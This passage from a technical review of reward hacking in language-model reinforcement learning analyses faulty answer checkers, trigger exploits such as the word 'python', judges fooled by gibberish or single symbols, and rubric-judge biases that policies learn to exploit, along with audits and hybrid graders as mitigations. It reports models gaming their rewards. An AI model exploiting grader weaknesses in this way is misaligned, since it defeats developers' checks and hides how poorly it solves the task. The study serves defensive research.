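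These wrong programs did not spread during training. Their share was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow when Zhang trained for twice as long. The model already wrote the same wrong programs before training, and they looked like real attempts to solve the problem. Two other models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, gave similar results. All three models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or much longer runs could give different results.

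The two studies agree if the spread of wrongly accepted answers depends on whether the policy can find the trigger and reuse it. The word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so each success made the next one more likely. In MBPP, each weak set of tests accepted different wrong programs, so a mistake that passed on one task usually earned nothing on another. The policy also had no information about which cases the tests omitted, so it could not learn to exploit those gaps, though its wrong programs sometimes passed by accident.

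Other exploits fit the same explanation. Helff and colleagues found lists of labels that were accepted on every logic task. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the single symbols that caused the collapse after 450 steps fooled the judge on many questions. The number of tasks an exploit works on also depends on the policy. A stronger model might identify tasks whose tests are probably thin and write code that handles only the obvious cases, so it could use the same strategy to exploit different gaps in many tests.

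Errors that a policy cannot reuse may still lower its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Audits

Moya, Thornley and Lin showed that the training record can't reveal whether accepted errors exist. They also proved that knowing hacks exist does not help to find or remove them. Suppose the checker accepts responses A and B, and only one is correct. The record is the same whichever is correct, so any adjustment that makes B rarer suppresses a hack if A is correct but a correct response if B is. This applies to KL penalties too, because they use only the policy and the checker's verdicts.

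New information has to come from outside. Moya and colleagues use audits, in which a person or a more reliable grader determines whether an accepted response is correct. Their method finds the change in the weights that would make the audited hacks less likely, then removes the part that would speed up or slow down the growth in acceptance. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so any probability the remaining change takes from hacks goes to correct responses. The change must also be strong enough to outweigh the checker's pressure toward hacks.

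In the digit task, this raised accuracy on new prompts from 2.2% to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The guarantee assumes accurate audits that cover every hack the policy produces, and it does not account for false rejections.

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses also takes a lot of work. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 512 responses per step and half of them accepted, it would require 64 audits per step and about 670,000 in total. Detecting hacks takes far fewer audits than correcting them this way. If 300 accepted responses chosen at random from the current policy contain no hacks, the hacked share is probably below 1%. Developers would need to repeat the check, since the share can grow.

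Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler correction, replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact checker on one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by the trigger "python". The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct sums, which satisfied both checkers.

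Developers can also audit the tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these rewards. The method finds only errors that the untrained model already makes, so it would miss any that the policy learns later.

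### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some of the evidence that training tolerates errors may reflect what the models could already do. Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B without checking its answers, rewarding only phrases such as "First, I need to". Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, almost as high as with 40% of the rewards flipped. Accuracy later fell because the model kept reconsidering its work until it reached the length limit. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason before this training, and that the rewards only brought out that ability.

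In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- Training algorithms limit, or clip, how far each update can change a token's probability. Clipping can favour habits the model already has, and this Qwen model has a useful habit of reasoning in the style of code.
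- The model may have seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Strong models may improve under almost any reward. The researchers who hold this view calculate that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and they found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

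*Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports a version of the third explanation, arguing that prior ability, and not contamination alone, determines how well a model withstands bad rewards. Random rewards helped models with the types of task they were already good at, and both Qwen and Llama improved on some of these. Random rewards did not help Llama with mathematics or either model with difficult logic puzzles.

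Qwen and Llama models also differ when the errors are systematic. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced reference answers with each model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still did better on new problems when nearly all the references were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had memorised the wrong answers.

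Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The 72.02% result with 40% of the rewards flipped is therefore weak evidence that other models would tolerate as much noise. This objection applies less to evidence of harm, because a model's existing ability cannot explain why its accuracy fell to 0.6% under one fault but reached 85.6% without it. Egashira and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on problems that no model could have seen before.

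## The trade-off between resistance to gaming and coverage

A checker's rules accept only certain answers, so persuasive writing has no effect on it. The same rules limit its coverage. A checker rejects correct answers in forms that its developers did not anticipate, and some tasks, such as writing a good short story, have no checker at all. Developers can extend coverage in both cases with learned graders, but a policy may then exploit those graders' errors.

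### Correct answers that checkers reject

Recall is the share of correct responses that a grader accepts. Huang and colleagues measured it for the same three answer checkers whose precision was about 99% or higher, using responses from a strong reasoning model with 32 billion parameters:

| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
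| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The VERL checker mostly compares strings, and its average recall over the four mathematical sets is 86%. The other two checkers also interpret LaTeX, the code in which models write formulas, and their average recall is 92% to 93%. Answers to general science questions vary more in form, and each of the three checkers rejected at least 42% of the correct ones.

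One rejected answer had n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the key had the equivalent "n choose 4". Another was 45°, where the key had π/4. These are equal only if the question asks for an angle, and a checker that compares only the two answers doesn't use the question.

Recall was also lower for stronger models. The Hugging Face checker accepted about 92% of the correct answers from two models that write long chains of reasoning, and a larger share of those from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the hardest questions, whose answers tend to be complicated and hard to match. A checker that works well at the start of a project may reject a larger share of correct answers as the models improve.

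Coverage depends heavily on the choice of software. The four checkers in Xin's audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of meaning-preserving rewrites, counting only the kinds each checker was designed to handle. Two of the four were different settings of the Hugging Face checker, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than mathematics, caused 93.0% of the failures under the default setting and 74.1% under the other. Models don't produce these rewrites as often as the audit did, so the figures show where checkers fail but do not estimate how often they fail in training.

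In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of about 250,000 maths problems four times. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses that had a final answer in the required box. Two language models re-graded these responses and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with only one verdict.

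The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, so it is much higher than the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses, of which the checker did not reject 774,000. If it accepted nearly all of those, it wrongly rejected about 10% of the correct answers, close to Huang and colleagues' results. The true rate would be higher if many of the 774,000 had no boxed answer.

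The most common cause of correct answers being rejected was ordinary language in either the answer or the key. Differences in formatting came next, then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. In a set of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

### What false rejections cost

A false rejection never rewards a wrong answer, but it can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 difficult problems, sampling eight responses per problem, and had language models re-grade the responses. Early in training, the checker found no correct response for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. In the 15% of problems that account for the difference, the policy had produced at least one correct response but all eight rewards were 0, so every advantage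 was also 0.

False rejections can also push the policy away from correct responses. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and the checker accepts only one. The accepted response has an advantage of +2.65, and the other correct response has −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. By the end of training, about half the problems had produced at least one false rejection.

A policy can often avoid false rejections by changing how it writes its answers. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that learned to add the box the Hugging Face checker looks for. Changing the format does little harm if every correct answer has an accepted form, but it doesn't help on a problem where the checker cannot recognise the right answer in any form the policy is likely to write.

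Developers often leave problems whose answers are hard to check out of training. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on questions with easily checked answers did poorly on hard-to-check ones. The loss of coverage can therefore affect what a model learns to do, as well as how quickly it learns.

Some researchers correct the training updates instead of the verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small model, uses the small model's verdicts to estimate the false-rejection rate, and adjusts the updates accordingly. When the researchers made a checker reject answers because of their format, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method assumes that the checker is equally likely to reject any correct answer, which is false if it always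 rejects correct answers written in certain forms.

### Tasks without a checker

To train the model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used programs to grade mathematics, code, science and logic, and reward models to grade general requests, including creative writing, editing, factual questions and role-play. One reward model scored helpfulness. Another, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", scored safety.

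The need for a checker also affected which reasoning tasks DeepSeek used. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. All 22,000 science questions were multiple choice, a format that is easy to grade but rewards lucky guesses. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where tests exist but take so long to run that they slow down training.

In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, but did not limit the rule-based rewards in this way. It had found that more steps with the preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, which it documented in a supplement.

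The scores at different stages suggest what a model misses if it trains only on tasks with a checker:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Before the last stage | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

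DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only with programs as graders, was almost as good at mathematics as the final model but much worse at general requests. The last stage of the final model's training barely changed its mathematics score but raised its two scores on general requests by 25 and 17 points.

These gains may overstate the improvement, because the policy may partly have learned to produce responses that language-model judges rate highly. Such judges score both general benchmarks, and DeepSeek had labelled its helpfulness comparisons with a judging prompt in the ArenaHard format. The low IFEval score has a different explanation, which is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training covered only reasoning. Programs can check the instructions in IFEval, such as a word limit, so the model could have trained on such tasks with a checker.

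DeepSeek says that reliable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, it used examples made by people and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. It considers longer training on such tasks an open problem.

### A checker first and a model second

The most direct way to recover falsely rejected answers is to send the checker's rejections to a language model. The checker still rewards correct answers in the standard form, and the model can only accept additional ones. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, this hybrid raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, and training took 25.7% longer.

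The benefit was greater on general science, where the checker missed more correct answers. On a set of graduate-level questions, the policy's score rose from 36.4% to 41.4% with the Hugging Face checker alone, and to 45.0% when the General-Verifier model re-graded the checker's rejections. With the fine-tuned judge that collapsed on mathematics, the score fell slightly, to 35.9%. A hybrid can be no more resistant to gaming than its second grader, because that model still grades the answers the checker rejects.

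The second grader also adds mistakes on ordinary answers. On Skywork-OR1, re-grading with the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues used in their main experiment raised recall from 87.7% to 90.3%. But it lowered precision from 98.8% to 95.4%, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%. General-Verifier did better on both measures, with 97.6% recall and 98.0% precision, although gibberish often fooled it in the robustness test.

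Xu and colleagues trained a model for this second step. According to Gupta and Joshi, it has 1.5 billion parameters, adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each training step only 6% longer. Its false-acceptance rate is unreported, so the risk of gaming is harder to judge than the gain. A more accurate second grader doesn't always help much. xVerify was far more accurate than the Hugging Face checker in tests, but it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points in the experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite.

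Another kind of hybrid keeps the exact match and adds penalties. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) applies this to multiple-choice medical questions, where models had learned to state an answer without reasoning or to put their reasoning in the wrong place. The composite reward subtracts a fixed penalty if too many words precede the reasoning section, and a second penalty if the reasoning is too similar to phrases such as "the correct answer is".

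The first penalty is a word count. The second uses a neural network to measure similarity, so part of the reward again depends on a learned grader. A policy could avoid the second penalty by revealing the answer in unusual words. Bin Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning and less hacking with good accuracy, but neither penalty tests whether the reasoning is medically sound.

### Rubrics scored by a judge

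A rubric makes it possible to reward responses to questions with many acceptable answers. For a question about how to treat a sprained ankle, the rubric might give two points for recommending rest and three for explaining when to see a doctor. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds the points. Each decision is narrower than an overall verdict on quality, and a person can read the criteria.

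The judge can still be wrong about a criterion. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge was measured against a panel of leading models. It gave credit for 10.3% of the medical criteria that responses had not met and denied credit for 6.8% of those they had met. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. As training went on, a growing share of the weak judge's new credits were wrong. Using a strong judge prevented this increase.

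The quality of a rubric depends on what its writer knows. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, policies scored 35.9 when trained with rubrics that drew on reference answers and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. Gupta and Joshi also report that incomplete rubrics degraded results gradually, whereas rubrics with reversed criteria lowered the score from 23.4 to 2.9.

Policies don't find every weakness in a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to find biases less closely tied to the task, so a short training run can make a judge look safer than it is.

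### Pairwise graders for writing

Writing has no reference answer, and a score for one story means little without another story to compare it with. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a grader that compares two responses. It writes criteria suited to the request, criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10.

The researchers trained this grader by reinforcement learning, using a program to check whether it gave the higher score to the response annotators preferred. This check is exact, but it measures agreement with past preferences. The policy then trains against the resulting network, which is a learned grader like any other.

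The method trains the policy by having it write a group of responses and picking one at random as the reference. A response gets an advantage of +1 if the grader prefers it to the reference and −1 otherwise. If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly every response gets the same verdict, so the method discards groups whose verdicts are too lopsided. With 16 responses, it keeps a group with 12 wins and 4 losses but discards one with 13 wins and 3 losses.

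The comparison with an ordinary reward model had mixed results:

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Pairwise grader |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's accuracy on creative writing preferences | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Policy's score on the researchers' own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Policy's score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Average length of a response | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of added self-justification | 417 | 58 |

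The pairwise grader was less accurate, only 7.5 points above chance, but the policy trained against it wrote shorter responses with much less praise of its own work. Jia and colleagues noticed that the other policy's writing had become largely unreadable gibberish during training. That policy still scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark, so the benchmark appears to share the reward model's weakness.

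The researchers' own test has a similar problem. Its scores come from another reward model, which they trained on preferences from the same 211 requests. They say this model agrees well with human judgements, but they do not show how it would rate text written to exploit it. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the pairwise grader may not explain all of the difference between their results.

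Human raters provided more direct evidence for a second pair of policies, both of which had already learned to write from examples. On 166 requests, they preferred the policy trained with the pairwise grader 28 times and the one trained with the ordinary reward model 18 times, a gap that could easily arise by chance. They saw no difference in the other 120.

Comparing two responses also introduces error, because their order can influence the verdict. Before reinforcement learning, the grader tended to prefer whichever response came second. After training, it chose the second response close to 50% of the time on average, and the researchers added a correction to reduce the variation between batches. They had to stop training the grader early because it was either always right or always wrong on more than 95% of the pairs, which left almost nothing to learn from.

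### The policy's own probability of the answer

Some questions have reference answers, such as a sentence explaining a chemical reaction, that no checker can reliably compare with a model's answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, which Gupta and Joshi survey, avoids the comparison. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer.

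When only one wording is correct, this method gives the same average reward as exact matching. Suppose the policy has written its reasoning and has a 0.6 probability of giving the reference answer. Exact matching would give a reward of 1 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.6. This method gives 0.6 every time, so the reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to write.

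Both methods also give too little reward when the policy writes correct answers in a different form from the reference. A policy that would write "1/2" with a probability of 0.5 and "0.5" with a probability of 0.4 is right 90% of the time, but its reward is only 0.5 if the reference is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the method replaces the false acceptances of a language-model judge with the false rejections of an exact match. Adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly.

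*RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, so one unlikely token lowers the reward much less. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their product is 0.08 and their average is 0.63. On general questions, RLPR scored a correct response higher than a wrong one in about 90% of pairs, compared with 69% for a model used as a judge and 61% for a rule-based checker.

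Averaging can also hide a low probability on the token that matters. If the reference is "the pressure increases" and the policy's reasoning points to a decrease, "the" and "pressure" are still likely and keep the average high. The reward would be lower than for correct reasoning, but not zero.

### A proof gate

Developers can also train on problems that have no reference answer. The simplest approach is to have the policy answer each problem several times and treat its most common answer as correct. Even when that answer is wrong, the grader still judges many responses correctly, because it rejects all the other wrong answers. Suppose three out of ten responses say 210, two give the correct answer of 204, and the other five give five different wrong answers. The grader wrongly rewards three responses and wrongly rejects two, but it correctly rejects the remaining five. In one experiment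 that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was correct only 37% of the time at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

A reward based on voting among the policy's own answers becomes easier to game as those answers grow more consistent, because the policy can earn the full reward by always giving the same wrong answer. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

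*JURY-RL* (2026) uses a proof checker to test the answer that wins the vote before rewarding it. Software translates the problem and the most common answer into a formal statement and looks for a proof, which Lean then checks. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. Two other models also did about as well as when trained on the true answers. The policy can't make a wrong answer pass by repeating it, since the vote only decides which answer Lean tests.

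The gate still relies on a correct translation of the problem. It can cover problems without an answer key, but only if software can both express them formally and find a proof. That requirement excludes almost everything DeepSeek gave to its reward models.

Other outside evidence can have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi report that obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers selected the problems deliberately, but not when they selected them at random.

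### Two graders compared

Suppose a strict grader accepts 60% of correct responses and no wrong ones, while a lenient grader accepts 95% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones. The lenient grader scores higher on J, a measure of how well rewards separate right from wrong responses, with 0.9 against 0.6.

If the errors are random, the lenient grader is usually the better choice. Under GRPO with large groups, it produces a larger gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers when more than about 9% of the policy's attempts are correct. Below that rate, the strict grader produces the larger gap. When the policy is right 2% of the time, only 28% of the responses the lenient grader accepts are correct. However, the lenient grader rewards at least one correct response in 26% of groups of 16, compared with 18% for the strict grader.

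With a KL penalty, the formula for the best possible policy shows where training would end. If β is 0.1, the share of correct responses at the end is:

| Grader and type of error | Policy starts at 50% correct | Policy starts at 2% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, rejects correct responses at random | 99.8% | 89% |
| Strict, rejects 40% of correct responses because of their form | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |
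| Lenient, errors at random | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Lenient, accepts one kind of wrong response every time | 92% | 20% |

In the last row, the 5% of wrong responses that the grader accepts all use the same shortcut, which earns slightly more reward on average than a correct response. If the policy starts at 2% correct, it ends up using the shortcut in about 80% of its responses. Without the KL penalty, the policy with the highest possible reward would use it every time.

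The strict grader does better when its false rejections depend on the answer's form than when they are random, because the policy can switch to the accepted form and earn the full reward. A policy that learns to trigger the lenient grader's errors stops solving the problem. This is the main reason to prefer the strict grader if nobody knows what kind of errors the lenient one makes.

The calculation also helps explain conflicting advice in the literature. Gupta and Joshi note that some researchers recommend precision above all, while others recommend the highest J. In this example, choosing the highest J is right when errors are random, and putting precision first is right when they are exploitable. Precision measured before training can't identify the dangerous case, because the lenient grader starts with the same precision in the last two rows.

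### A law or a limit of present graders

The trade-off is unavoidable for a single grader with an adjustable pass mark. If a reward model's pass mark drops from 0.9 to 0.5, every response that passed before still passes, so the number of wrong responses accepted can't fall. The lower mark can only add more responses, some right and some wrong.

A better grader can improve resistance to gaming and coverage at the same time. In Huang and colleagues' tests on DeepscaleR, the Qwen-Math checker had 94% recall and the VERL checker had 86%, while the precision of both rounded to 100%. The failures that Xin traced to spaces and full stops are easy to fix, and a checker that ignores a final full stop can still reject a wrong number. Of the four checkers in Xin's audit, the one that accepted the most rewrites also rejected every whole number that was off by one. For short mathematical answers, much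 of the current loss of coverage therefore comes from unfinished software.

Learned graders can also improve. When xVerify re-graded the Skywork-OR1 answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected, recall rose from 87.7% to 95.8% and precision stayed at about 99%. There was also no visible hacking of xVerify during its training run.

It is mathematically impossible for a sound checker of arbitrary expressions or programs to reward every correct answer, although developers can always add rules to cover more of them. This limit explains little of the lost coverage in the datasets researchers have measured, where most answers are numbers or short formulas.

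Graders also have to keep up as policies improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a learned grader that works without a reference answer. As the model writing the answers grew stronger, the share of wrong answers that the grader rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The grader also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The study did not involve training, but it suggests that both kinds of error can get worse together on difficult work.

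The case for a permanent trade-off is strongest for tasks like creative writing, where two careful readers can disagree about which story is better without either being wrong. Jia and colleagues quote a Chinese saying that there is no absolute first place in the literary arts. Even a flawless program could only apply a standard that someone had chosen, and a policy trained against it would learn to meet only that standard.
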